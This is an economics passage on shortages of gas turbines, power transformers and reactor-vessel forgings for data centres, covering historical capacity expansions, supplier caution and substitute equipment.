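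Construction contractors are in short supply too. Strazik said that customers with turbine slots for the early 2030s were still securing contractors. These customers need both a contractor and a gas pipeline before their reservations can become firm orders, so the 63 GW of reservations in June included projects that could not yet have used a turbine.

### Ordering early

Developers usually deal with the wait by ordering equipment before the rest of the project is certain. Large cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a data centre, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Sightline found that developers who had secured power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online quickly, Axios reported. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the 20-year contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft,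 according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

The buyer has to pay a deposit, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that 10 to 15% has become standard for on-site power systems. On the same terms, a 400-megawatt turbine priced at $316 million would require $32 million to $47 million in advance. If the buyer borrowed the deposit at an assumed 8% a year, four years of interest would add $11 million to $17 million.

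These costs are small compared with the income a large data centre loses if it opens a year late. But the developer may lose the deposit if the project fails, and a small company may not be able to raise the money. Latitude Media reported that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Inexperience and late orders probably explain part of this.

An early order can also leave a buyer with the wrong equipment. If Oracle had paid deposits on turbines for New Mexico, it would have had to sell them, move them or renegotiate when it switched to fuel cells. Such changes can be expensive; SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after changing its procurement plans. Flamanville's problem was a fault in the vessel's domes. Creusot made them in 2006 and 2007, so the fault was discovered only after years of work had gone into a site designed around them.

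### When the component sets the date

The basic calculation is simple:

completion = the later of component delivery and site readiness + installation and testing

With the average American wait of about 29 months, the developer of a data centre that takes 12 to 18 months to build needs to order its power transformer 11 to 17 months before construction starts. If the wait is four years, the developer needs to order it two and a half to three years before construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the whole process, starting with buying the land, can take more than four years. A developer who orders the transformer when buying the land will usually have it in time, while one who waits until construction begins probably won't.

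Heavy turbines are harder to schedule because their queue is longer. Suppose a developer orders one in 2026 for delivery in 2030. If the permits, pipeline and foundations are ready by 2028, the turbine causes a two-year delay that faster production would shorten. If the pipeline can't open until 2032, the turbine arrives two years early and faster production wouldn't help.

Construction at recent reactor sites has been so slow that forges had years to spare in delivering the vessels. A country that built reactors much faster, or ordered many at once, would lose most of this slack.

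Ordering early affects which customers get turbines first, but it doesn't increase the supply. If factories can make 20 GW of turbines a year, developers can't complete more than 20 GW of new turbine capacity a year for long. They may complete less if too few sites have gas, permits and contractors. Factory output limits the total only when more sites are ready for turbines than there are turbines to install.

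## How fast has capacity grown before, and why do suppliers hold back?

When factory output is the limit, the wait shortens only as fast as suppliers expand. Capacity has sometimes grown quickly. Japan Steel Works tripled its capacity for reactor forgings in about four years, and the US government quadrupled the force of the country's heavy forging presses within a decade. But orders for reactor parts fell just as the new capacity was ready, and orders for gas turbines collapsed after the boom around 2000. Suppliers have good reason to fear another drop in orders, and some may also profit from scarcity.

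The capacity doubling time is the time in which a plant or industry doubles the yearly output it can sustain. If growth is steady, it follows from the capacity at two dates:

doubling time = years between the dates × ln 2 ÷ ln (final capacity ÷ starting capacity)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A plant that triples its capacity in four years has a doubling time of 4 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.5 years.

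### Reactor forgings, 2007 to 2011

In 2007 Japan Steel Works could make about four vessel sets a year. Utilities in several countries were planning new reactors. In the year to March 2009, orders at the company's electric and nuclear power division rose 40% to 59.9 billion yen, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear component orders bolster JSW results*.

Japan Steel Works first planned to double its capacity by mid-2011. In December 2008, following a long-term supply agreement with Areva, it decided to triple it by mid-2012 instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works to triple capacity*. The first phase, completed in March 2010, included a forging shop with heavy cranes, heat treatment facilities and a second 14,000-tonne press. The two phases cost 80 billion yen (about $840 million) in total. By early 2011 the works could make twelve sets a year, according to the World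 Nuclear Association.

New capacity also has a gestation lag, the time between starting to build it and its first full output. According to World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain*, customers would not notice the increase until mid-2012, when components from the new shop would be finished. The company began the expansion in 2008, so the lag was about four years. Building the press itself can take less time. North American Forgemasters began rebuilding two bays for its 10,000-ton press in June 2014 and forged the first part 18 months later, according to New Equipment Digest's *Landmark Open-Die Press is Fulfilling Great Expectations*. That plant makes much smaller parts, which take less time to finish.

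The expansion was a large investment for Japan Steel Works, and it made sense only if the new orders kept coming. It cost about 10 billion yen for each set added to annual capacity. In total, it cost more than twice the company's profit of 35.9 billion yen in the year to March 2009, and almost seven times that year's sales of large components for the reactor side of nuclear plants, which were about 12 billion yen.

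Other companies were expanding at the same time. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries spent 15 billion yen to double its capacity for reactor vessels and other large components. In 2006 the Chinese government authorised major investment by three state-owned manufacturers, and the country's capacity more than doubled from its 2007 level to about ten sets a year. The Russian forge Izhora doubled its production of large forgings from 2011. Doosan invested in a larger press.

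During the boom, the nuclear blog Atomic Insights argued in *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* that few companies could make the largest forgings mainly because demand had long been low. The rapid expansion partly supports this. But if low demand had kept companies out, they also had to worry that demand would fall again.

The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, around the time Japan Steel Works finished tripling its capacity to twelve sets of reactor forgings a year. The company then expected orders to fill only 70% of that capacity. That would still be more than eight sets a year, twice what it could make in 2007, so the investment wasn't wasted, but the company probably never had to make all twelve.

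Later in 2011 the company's president hoped to sell six or seven large products a year overseas, worth 45 to 50 billion yen, World Nuclear News reported. If each "product" meant the parts for one reactor, these orders would use a little over half of the works' capacity.

Some smaller suppliers did worse. Japan's IHI completed a new steam generator factory in Yokohama in 2011, and its nuclear business has halved since then. In India, Larsen & Toubro signed agreements with four foreign reactor vendors in 2009. By early 2021, only the agreement with the Russian vendor seemed to have led to anything, according to the World Nuclear Association.

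### American heavy presses in the 1950s

The presses in the US Air Force's Heavy Press Program were designed to shape aluminium aircraft parts in closed dies, not to forge reactor vessel rings from huge steel ingots. The program is still a useful comparison because the government paid for the machines and took most of the risk.

Germany built several very large presses during the Second World War. In 1946 the Soviet Union took one of 33,000 tons, and the United States took two of 16,500 tons. The American company Wyman-Gordon began operating an 18,000-ton press that year. In the early 1950s a House subcommittee approved $389 million for 20 large presses, according to TIME's *Secret Weapon*. The final programme produced ten working presses for $279 million. Four were forging presses and six were extrusion presses, which push metal through a shaped opening.

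By May 1955, Wyman-Gordon was using a new 35,000-ton forging press, and the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had started a 35,000-ton press and a 50,000-ton press. The U.S. Information Service's *Giant Forging Presses America's Biggest Tools* reported that a second 50,000-ton press was due to start in June. The four new presses raised the combined force of the country's largest closed-die presses from 51,000 tons to 221,000 tons in nine years, a doubling time of about 4.3 years.

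All four presses started within a few months of each other, so growth was less even than this average suggests. Assuming the builders needed four years from the first contracts to production, the doubling time during construction was about two years.

Alcoa operated its presses under a lease, according to TIME's *Heavy-Duty Work*, and the Air Force was also buying the aircraft that used the forged parts. Republic Aviation designed its F-105 fighter-bomber around the programme before the presses were ready. Without the presses, the plane's wing assembly would have needed 18 separately machined pieces. Another company expected to cut the cost of a jet bomber part from $620 to about $500 by forging it instead of machining it from solid metal.

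The government ordered more presses than it needed, even though it had its own aircraft to build. A fifth forging press, of 20,000 tons, went into storage unassembled. But most of the other presses have been used for decades, and eight of the ten are still operating. A private investor in 1955 could hardly have counted on income so far ahead.

### The gas turbine boom of 1998 to 2002

The third expansion came when independent power producers, which build power stations to sell electricity, began ordering gas turbines in large numbers. Yearly sales had peaked at 9 to 10 GW in the mid-1980s but exceeded 60 GW in the new boom, according to RICHES's *Footnote to History*, a text in a University of Central Florida archive. Makers rationed their production slots and asked for non-refundable deposits. They also put favoured American customers first and gave up some foreign orders because they had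 no turbines to sell.

In the last quarter of 2001, GE delivered 86 heavy-duty gas turbines, 18% more than a year earlier. At that rate, deliveries would double in 4.2 years. Deliveries of aeroderivative turbines rose 77% to 46. Deliveries of both types together rose by a third, a rate at which they would double in 2.4 years.

Growth was probably faster at the start of the boom. GE (2002) reported that the number of its heavy-duty turbines in service had nearly doubled in four years. If GE had built the original fleet at a steady rate over 20 years, doubling it in four would have meant delivering turbines at an average of five times that rate.

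GE Vernova shipped 13 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026, while GE delivered 86 turbines in three months in late 2001. Modern turbines are larger, so these counts exaggerate the difference in capacity. But if the 2001 turbines averaged just 100 megawatts each (a guess), they added up to 8.6 GW. GE Vernova's plan for 2030 amounts to 7.5 GW a quarter, including aeroderivatives. The company may therefore be planning to produce less capacity per quarter in 2030 than GE did in late 2001.

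By then the boom was ending. Sansom and Schaal wrote in *Why it happened?* (2002) that developers had planned 380 GW of new power stations when the country had 750 GW. At the industry's normal growth rate of 2 to 3% a year, that was enough for 14 to 21 years. In October 2001 the American securities regulator announced an investigation of Enron, an energy trading company that soon collapsed. Within six months, developers had abandoned almost a quarter of the planned capacity.

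GE's management did not foresee how large the fall would be. In December 2001 its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might decline "a little" the next year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). Seven months later, GE forecast that its American orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more over two years and announced 2,500 job cuts. Forecast International's *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market* also missed the fall, predicting that production would keep rising until 2006.

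The market did not match its 2002 level until 2024, judging by Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*, which called 2024 the best year in 22 years for both units and megawatts. Before then, it went through another slump. The magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018* reported that GE had announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business and was preparing for a world market as small as 30 GW in 2018. Many of the managers who now decide on new factories will remember that slump.

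GE found uses for some of what it had built. It moved generator production out of its plant in Pensacola, Florida, and began making wind turbine blades there. The turbines it had sold also needed maintenance for decades, which supported its service business.

### Is the present expansion slower?

The table compares the three expansions with GE Vernova's plan for 2026 to 2030. The measures differ, so only the doubling times can be compared, and only roughly.

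| Expansion | Period | Growth | Cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works, reactor forgings | 2007 to early 2011 | 4 to 12 vessel sets a year | 80 billion yen | 2.5 years |
| Heavy Press Program, large forging presses | 1946 to 1955 | 51,000 to 221,000 tons of total force | $279 million, including extrusion presses | 4.3 years |
| GE, heavy-duty turbines | end of 2000 to end of 2001 | about 73 to 86 turbines a quarter | not given | 4.2 years |
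| GE Vernova plan, all gas turbines | 2026 to 2030 | 20 to 30 GW a year | not given | 6.8 years |

GE Vernova's plan is the slowest of the four, but its doubling time depends on the starting date. Before the middle of 2026 the company was making about 3 GW a quarter, or 12 GW a year. Counting from mid-2026, reaching 30 GW in 2030 would mean a doubling time of about three years. Counting from mid-2025, when the company began hiring for the increase, the doubling time is nearly four years. The present expansion is therefore similar to earlier ones if it includes the jump in 2026, and much slower after that.

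Japan Steel Works also started from a small base. To triple its capacity, it needed only one more giant press, plus the furnaces and machine tools to go with it. A company or country with ten such presses would need many more to triple its output, and far more customers to keep them busy. We therefore can't assume that capacity could double several times in a row as quickly as it has doubled in the past.

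### A British press that lost its loan

During the last nuclear upswing, Sheffield Forgemasters planned to install a 15,000-tonne press that would have let it make the largest reactor vessels. After a two-year search for finance, it received an offer of an £80 million government loan in March 2010 and said it could supply vessels within three years of installing the press, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear press confirmed for Sheffield Forgemasters*. The company and Westinghouse were to provide the rest of the £140 million cost.

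A new government took office in May and cancelled the loan in June as part of wider spending cuts (World Nuclear News' *Forgemasters denied by government cuts*). Westinghouse left its offer open, but Forgemasters suspended the project in July. A committee of MPs criticised the decision and asked the government to keep looking for funds (World Nuclear News' *Find funds for Forgemasters, government told*).

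In *Forgemasters Written Ministerial Statement*, the business secretary, Vince Cable, called the project worthwhile and said the government had cancelled the loan only because it couldn't afford it. He also said that a small company struggles to finance such a large project because debt may threaten its survival, while selling new shares leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the business.

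Forgemasters' chief executive, Graham Honeyman, owned 49% of the company, and 65% of its shop-floor workers held shares. He said that a private investor would want more or less all of the shares in return for funding the press, and that bank interest was too high. The shareholders expected to earn more by growing the existing business.

With hindsight, their caution looks reasonable. The press would have started work in about 2013, when Japan Steel Works had spare capacity and few Western utilities were ordering reactors. But Britain also lacked the press later, when it might have been useful. The state-owned company is now installing one that should be ready in 2028, about 15 years after the first would have been.

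### Why waiting can pay

A company that builds a factory can't easily get its money back if demand disappears. Some machine tools can make other products, but few buyers want a used transformer test hall or a 14,000-tonne press. A company that builds too late, however, loses sales. An example with invented numbers shows how these risks compare.

Suppose a factory costs $500 million, opens at once and earns $120 million a year for as long as demand lasts. When demand ends, the factory is worth nothing. Its owners want a return of 10% a year, so $110 next year is worth $100 to them today. The value today of *n* years of profit is:

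value = yearly profit × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Ten years of profit are worth $737 million today, and four years are worth $380 million. The owners therefore gain $237 million if demand lasts ten years, but lose $120 million if it lasts only four. They break even on average when:

probability that demand lasts = loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 120 ÷ 357 ≈ 34%

If the owners think there is at least a one-in-three chance that demand will last, building now is better than never building. But they can also wait. Suppose that waiting a year would show them for certain whether demand will last. They would then build only if it will, and they would still have nine years of sales. The option to wait is worth $174 million today, multiplied by the probability of lasting demand.

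At a probability of 50%, building now is worth $59 million on average, while waiting is worth $87 million. The owners should wait even though the factory would probably make money. Building now is the better choice only if the probability is at least about 65%. In practice, one more year rarely settles the question, so waiting is worth less than $87 million. The example also assumes that no rival takes the customers in the meantime.

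Construction time makes the decision harder. If the factory takes two years to build and demand starts today, the owners miss the first two years of sales. They then gain only $29 million if demand lasts ten years and lose $328 million if it lasts four, so building would make sense only if they were at least 92% sure that demand would last ten years.

Scarcity eventually raises prices enough to change this. If the same factory could earn $180 million a year, the required probability would fall from 92% to 45%. But high prices encourage suppliers to build only if they expect those prices to last until the factory opens, and those prices probably won't last if every maker expands at once.

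Suppliers can also reduce the risk by expanding in small steps, as GE Vernova is doing with an investment of more than $160 million at its Greenville works. If orders fall, the company can stop buying machines before it has paid for a whole new factory. The maintenance work it expects in the 2030s would also use some of the new capacity.

### Caution or market power?

A company with few rivals has another reason to hold back, because extra output can lower the price of everything it sells. Suppose a maker sells 20 turbines a year at a profit of $30 million each, or $600 million in total. If it builds a factory to make five more a year, and lower prices cut the profit on each turbine to $24 million, it still earns $600 million and has no extra profit to cover the cost of the factory.

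A newcomer that built the same factory would earn $120 million a year, because it has no existing sales to protect. Newcomers would soon end the shortage if the market were easy to enter, but few companies can cast the blades or qualify as turbine makers. The established firms therefore have more freedom to wait, even without an agreement among themselves.

Some evidence from the turbine market fits this explanation. On GE Vernova's call with investors in July 2026, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled the company saying that it might expand further if its backlog and reservations exceeded about five times its yearly capacity. At that level, a new customer would wait about five years. In GE Vernova (2026), Strazik said he felt "very balanced" about the supply of heavy turbines and the demand for them over the next five to six years, even though some buyers can't get one before 2031.

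GE Vernova wasn't short of money either, as its payments to shareholders show. But this doesn't prove the company was keeping turbines scarce, because it still needed more castings and forgings to expand. A cautious company might also ask for a five-year queue after the busts of 2002 and 2018.

Transformers offer a better test because many more companies make them, and no single one can do much to keep prices high by not expanding. Yet these companies have also been slow to expand. BloombergNEF's Eva Gonzalez Isla told pv magazine that manufacturers are cautious because they see the present demand as "another quick wave". The small foundries that BCG interviewed gave similar reasons. If suppliers in a competitive market hold back after losing money in earlier booms, fear of another bust probably explains much of the caution among turbine makers too.

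Market power matters more for how long suppliers stay cautious. A transformer maker that waits too long to expand may lose customers to a rival. A turbine maker can wait with less risk because its two main competitors are also sold out for years. If one of them expanded much faster than expected, it would lose this protection, because prices would fall anyway and the makers that stayed small would lose sales.

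### Who can take the risk?

Buyers can make expansion more attractive by paying deposits that they lose if they cancel. Suppose customers of the factory that opens at once have paid $80 million in such deposits. If demand ends after four years, the owners lose $40 million instead of $120 million, and the required probability of lasting demand falls from 34% to 14%. For the factory that takes two years to build, the same deposits lower it only from 92% to 89%, because the possible loss is much larger.

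Deposits have been unusually large in the current turbine boom. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova received $6.4 billion in cash from changes in working capital, mostly because of higher down payments on orders and slot reservations. These payments are funding its expansion.

Turbine makers took non-refundable deposits before the bust of 2002, and Japan Steel Works received one with each advance order for large nuclear components. But a customer who no longer needs a turbine may prefer losing a 10% deposit to paying the other 90% of the price. The deposit can cover part of the manufacturer's loss, but it doesn't replace the work for the factory. Foundries and forges further down the supply chain are also exposed to cancellations unless their own customers pay them in advance.

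Long contracts offer more protection because customers commit to future orders as well as providing money. Hitachi Energy uses frame agreements, in which a customer commits to a target volume of transformers across several projects instead of ordering them one by one. Its transformer chief, Bruno Melles, told pv magazine that these agreements and capacity reservation contracts help the company decide when to expand. Gonzalez Isla says that the larger volumes also attract the manufacturers' own suppliers.

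But a contract is only as reliable as the buyer's own business. When Areva signed its long agreement with Japan Steel Works, it expected to build five or six nuclear plants a year, but it built far fewer. Contracts also end long before the equipment wears out, so a supplier with a ten-year agreement still has to find work for a press that may last 60 years.

Some buyers take on the risk by purchasing a supplier. In September 2025 the Indian solar manufacturer Waaree Energies paid $21 million for 64% of Kotsons, a transformer maker with a capacity of 4,000 MVA. Waaree plans to use the transformers in its own projects and sell them to others. The purchase added no capacity by itself, but Waaree knows its own future needs better than an outside supplier, so it may be more willing to expand the factory.

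Governments can take risks that are too large for one company. They can lend money cheaply, guarantee a loan, promise to buy a minimum amount or own the plant themselves. In the American press programme, the Air Force paid for the machines and bought the aircraft made with them. China's state-owned manufacturers had a similar advantage, because the government that approved their expansion also controlled the country's reactor programme. A loan alone gives a company less protection. Sheffield Forgemasters would still have had to repay the £80 million if its new press had stood idle.

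State ownership moves the risk to taxpayers, who may also be left with an idle factory. Soviet planners designed the Atommash plant at Volgodonsk to make eight sets of reactor components a year. According to the World Nuclear Association, the plant completed its first large reactor vessel in 1981 but had made only 14 by 1986, and five of those were still at the factory. Atommash went bankrupt in 1997 and did no nuclear work for about 20 years.

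A subsidiary of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom took over the idle Atommash works in 2012 and spent 3 billion roubles upgrading it. It took about three years to produce the first new reactor vessel, which left the works in October 2015, and seven or eight years to reach a capacity of five a year, by 2020. That was still well below what Soviet planners had intended.

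## Can buyers get round the shortage with other equipment?

Buyers who can't wait for suppliers to expand can often use other equipment at a higher price. This works best for heavy gas turbines, because smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells also generate electricity from gas, and some are available about three years sooner. Buyers of large transformers have fewer good options. Buyers who can't get the largest reactor forgings can today either choose a different reactor or have the parts welded together from smaller pieces.

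### Smaller turbines and old jet engines

The average wait for a gas turbine in the United States had reached six years by November 2026, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Bobby Noble of the research institute EPRI estimated in March that smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months (The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*).

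Many buyers have turned to aeroderivative turbines. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them and for 52 heavy-duty turbines. It shipped 16 aeroderivatives that quarter, a pace at which the 61 orders would take almost a year to deliver. The data centre developer Crusoe ordered 29 units of 35 MW each, or about 1 GW in total, in December 2024 and June 2025. According to NS Energy's *Crusoe Scales AI Data Centres with 29 Aeroderivative Turbines*, the factory assembles 95% of each unit, so little work remains to be done on site.

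GE Vernova's two main aeroderivative models come from the same family as the CF6 jet engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*. Their blades therefore depend on the foundries that already supply airlines and heavy turbine makers. Some turbine blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, and one of Elon Musk's companies plans to make its own blades (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*).

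Buyers can turn to retired jet engines, which already contain their castings. The American company ProEnergy converts engines from old Boeing airliners into 48-megawatt generators on trailers, which it can start within 30 days of delivery. In April 2026 Crusoe ordered 13 turbines from the company, totaling 650 megawatts. In *US AI data centres turn to retired jet engines*, Mathur reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration estimated that the engines of 4,000 retired military jets at one Arizona base could generate 40 gigawatts. That is more than half of the world's yearly turbine production, but buyers can use this stock only once, and many of the engines may be too worn to run day and night.

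Converted engines burn more fuel and pollute more than modern power station turbines. Mathur reports that the permit for eight of them at a Mississippi data centre allows twice the carbon monoxide rate of other turbines on the site. Jacobs says in *AI data centers are turning to jet engines and diesel* that ProEnergy now builds more of its components from scratch. It too will therefore probably need new castings.

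Other buyers look for used power station turbines. A buyer of power equipment told Reuters that well-maintained units sell for $1,500 to $1,700 per kilowatt and refurbished ones for about $1,300. New turbines cost $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Two small used turbines recently sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years, which is longer than Noble's estimate for smaller machines. Used turbines sell for less partly because they may have an unclear maintenance history and little life left. Noor Qureshi of Enverus, an energy research firm, doubts that used turbines can offset much of the delay, because there are few to spare.

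### Piston engines

A gas engine works much like a car engine, with pistons that turn a crankshaft and a generator. Its fuel burns in short bursts and water cools the cylinder walls, so it doesn't need single-crystal blades and avoids the worst of the casting shortage. Gas engines still need large crankshafts, engine blocks, turbochargers and generators, and a sudden rise in orders could make any of these scarce.

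The Finnish company Wärtsilä (2026) announced in April that it would supply 42 engines, totalling 790 megawatts, for a data centre in Texas. The engines should arrive in 2028, and the plant should be fully running in late 2029. A week earlier, Wärtsilä (2026) had announced a 412-megawatt order in Ohio, with operation expected in early 2028, less than two years after the order. The Texas engines convert about 50% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with over 60% for the best combined-cycle stations.

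Wärtsilä's orders from American data centres reached about 3 GW between spring 2025 and November 2026. The Austria-based engine maker INNIO took a single 450 MW order in September (INNIO 2026). Jacobs reports that Cummins has sold data centres more than 39 GW of diesel generators, but most of these are for emergencies. Running them all the time would use expensive fuel and might breach their air permits.

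Buyers of these generators may also have to wait. In late September 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from the Texas supplier OnePWR, according to the Financial Times. Reuters said in *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* that it could not verify the report. The price, about $2,000 per kilowatt, includes engineering and construction help.

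Anthropic shortened its wait for gas generators by taking over OnePWR's place in Caterpillar's queue, which added no generators to the total supply. OnePWR had ordered them about two years earlier but needed outside finance. Caterpillar should deliver them over the next two years, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт*, so some may arrive nearly four years after the original order, though OnePWR's lack of money may explain part of that time. Caterpillar is preparing to expand its production of large engines and turbines.

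### Fuel cells

A solid oxide fuel cell makes electricity by combining gas with oxygen across thin ceramic plates, without burning the gas. Bloom Energy of California, the largest supplier of these cells to data centres, delivered one system to Oracle in about 55 days, according to IWR Online's *Gas-Fired Power Plants* (2026).

Bloom has also expanded much faster than the turbine makers. In October 2025 it planned to reach 2 GW of yearly capacity by December 2026 (Bleeker, 2025). A year later it was approaching 5 GW and had spent only $231 million on capital investment in 2026 (International Business Times' *Bloom Energy Stock Slides 11% Even After Revenue Soars 138%*). Fuel cells consist of many small, identical units, so a factory can add production lines without giant presses or test halls.

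Actual deliveries are well below 5 GW. According to Energy Central, the American utility AEP bought 1 GW of Bloom's fuel cells in January 2026 for $2.65 billion, or $2,650 per kilowatt. Bloom expects revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2026. Even if all of it came from fuel cells, it would pay for 1.7 GW at AEP's price. Introl's *Fuel Cells* puts the AEP order at roughly 900 MW, which would raise the price to about $2,940 per kilowatt.

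The main technical doubt is how long the cells last. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* finds contracts that guarantee an efficiency of 46.9 to 48.8%, and argues that systems in the field don't perform as promised. An investment fund affiliated with Hunterbrook can trade on its reporting, so this conclusion needs independent confirmation. But GE Vernova, which is building its own automated fuel cell line, also considers cell life the fundamental question. It is testing its cells through 2026 and doesn't expect to discuss sales with customers until 2027. If cells wear out early, part of each year's production will go to replacements.

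### Solar power with batteries

A large solar farm needs no gas, and builders can usually finish one within a year or two of getting permits. But many buyers waiting for turbines want electricity at all hours, so solar power with storage is "not a straightforward swap", as pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) puts it.

Suppose a data centre needs a constant 1 GW, and its solar panels average 18% of their maximum output. If batteries supply it for 14 hours a day and lose 10% of the energy they store, the owner needs nearly 6 GW of panels and 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At assumed prices of $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the panels and batteries cost about $8.7 billion. The owner saves the cost of gas but still needs another source of power for cloudy weeks and the winter.

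Factories can already supply enough solar panels, since the world installs several hundred gigawatts a year. Land, permits and the grid connection are harder limits. A solar farm that sends its power over the grid also needs step-up transformers, which have long lead times too. Batteries beside the panels can store some of the midday output before it reaches the transformers, so the farm can use smaller ones.

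### One gigawatt compared

A developer who buys 1 GW of heavy turbines for delivery in mid-2031 would have full power around the end of 2032 if work on site takes 18 months. Aeroderivatives shipped two years earlier, as in Strazik's example, would be running by the end of 2029. Wärtsilä's Texas engines, ordered in spring 2026, should also reach full power around the end of 2029.

The table is based on constant operation and a gas price of $14 per megawatt-hour of energy in the fuel, or about $4 per million British thermal units. The turbine prices are the BNP Paribas estimates that Utility Dive reported. The engine price comes from Anthropic's deal, which includes some work on site and may cover other types of generator. Both turbine efficiencies are round numbers.

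| | Heavy turbines, combined cycle | Aeroderivatives | Gas engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilowatt | $950 | $1,800 | about $2,000 |
| Efficiency | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Energy in gas burned each year | 14.6 TWh | 21.9 TWh | 17.5 TWh |
| Yearly gas bill | $204 million | $307 million | $245 million |
| Full power | end of 2032 | end of 2029 | late 2029 |
| Time gained | none | 3 years | about 3 years |

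The aeroderivatives cost $850 million more, and they burn 50% more gas. If the developer kept them for 20 years and needed a 10% return, the higher purchase price would add about $100 million a year and the extra gas another $102 million. Together, these add about $23 per megawatt-hour. Engines use less gas than aeroderivatives, but their price isn't directly comparable with the equipment prices for turbines.

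A developer could also run the aeroderivatives for three years and sell them when the heavy turbines start. Used turbines now sell for 15 to 40% less than new ones, based on the prices in Reuters' report. At that discount, the developer would lose $270 million to $720 million on the resale, before interest. If the shortage had ended by then, the loss could be much larger.

An AI company may consider this a small price for three more years of operation. If a 1 GW data centre cost $40 billion (an illustrative round figure), the extra $850 million would add about 2%. An aluminium smelter or a rural electricity cooperative would find it much harder to pay an extra $23 per megawatt-hour.

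### Substitutes for a large transformer

Some buyers refurbish old transformers while they wait for new ones, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. A repair shop can often replace the windings and reuse the core, which avoids the shortage of electrical steel. The work usually takes months instead of years, but it requires an old unit with the right voltage and a sound core, as well as copper wire, insulation and sometimes new bushings.

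A standard transformer design saves engineering time and lets a factory reuse its drawings and tools. Utilities could also share spare units more easily. But a standard transformer uses the same winding machines and test hall as a custom one, so standardizing shortens the queue only if the factory can finish more transformers in the same time.

A buyer can also replace one large transformer with several smaller ones, which more factories can make and hauliers can move more easily. This takes more material. If engineers double every dimension of a transformer, the core carries four times as much magnetic flux and the wires carry four times as much current, so the rating rises 16-fold. The weight rises only eightfold. In general:

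weight ∝ rating^(3/4)

Two half-size units therefore weigh about 19% more in total than one large unit, and four quarter-size units weigh about 41% more. They also waste correspondingly more electricity. Real designs don't follow the rule exactly, because a smaller unit on a 400,000-volt line still needs insulation and bushings for that voltage. Four units would also need four sets of these bushings, which are already scarce. Splitting a transformer therefore makes most sense at lower voltages.

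Imports offer a quicker way to use spare capacity. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories abroad will fill. It could not do this before it took full ownership of Prolec GE. Buyers who already use the company avoid the slow process of approving an unfamiliar maker, although tariffs may still raise the price.

Solid-state transformers are much further from replacing large units. They use electronic switches to turn the grid's slow alternating current into one that reverses thousands of times a second. The voltage in each turn of wire depends on the frequency, the strength of the magnetism and the area of the core:

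voltage per turn ∝ frequency × magnetic field × core area

At 10,000 hertz, a transformer core could in principle have 1/200 of the cross-sectional area it needs at 50 hertz. The actual saving is smaller because designers use a weaker magnetic field in the core to limit heating. The electronic switches that produce the higher frequency also add cost and waste some power.

By July 2026 GE Vernova had built a 5-megawatt prototype for indoor use and planned to deliver it to a large cloud company later that year. It was also developing a 6-megawatt outdoor version, for which it expected the first orders in 2027 at the earliest. It would take twenty of the prototypes to match the smallest large power transformer, and they are designed to distribute power inside data centres, not to connect to high-voltage lines.

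Data centres can avoid large transformers by generating their own power. Wärtsilä's Texas plant will be off the grid, so it can supply the site without a high-voltage connection. The owner has to install spare generators because the grid can't serve as a backup.

### Substitutes for the largest forgings

A smaller reactor can have a smaller vessel with a thinner wall. For a cylinder under pressure, roughly:

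wall thickness = pressure × radius ÷ permitted stress in the steel

Halving the radius of a reactor vessel halves the wall thickness it needs, so a ring of the same height weighs a quarter as much. The American company NuScale has designed a 77-megawatt reactor with a vessel about three metres wide, and the American regulator approved the design in 2025. However, a 1,000-megawatt station would need 13 of these vessels.

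Other small reactors still have wide vessels. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 produces 300 megawatts, less than a third of the output of Westinghouse's AP1000, yet both vessels are about four metres across inside. The BWRX-300 runs at about half the pressure, so its wall can be thinner and it may not need the very largest ingots. But its vessel is roughly twice as tall, so it needs more rings for each megawatt.

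The first BWRX-300 is under construction at Darlington in Ontario, and the utility aims to finish it by the end of 2030. The approved budget for four reactors there is C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. Later units may be cheaper, but many orders at once could make medium-sized forgings scarce as well.

Reactor makers can also build a large vessel from smaller pieces. Many older American vessels are made of thick, curved steel plates welded together. Nuclear codes allow this method, but the vertical welds near the core have to withstand decades of radiation. Some early weld metal contained too much copper, which made it turn brittle faster. Modern welds contain less copper but still need extra inspections.

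Electron-beam welding could make additional joints much more quickly. In ordinary arc welding, workers fill a thick joint with many layers of metal. A strong electron beam in a vacuum can melt through the whole wall in one pass. In 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters used this method to make four welds in a full-size model of a small reactor vessel, three metres wide with walls 20 centimetres thick. The welding took less than 24 hours, and the company said the same work normally takes about a year.

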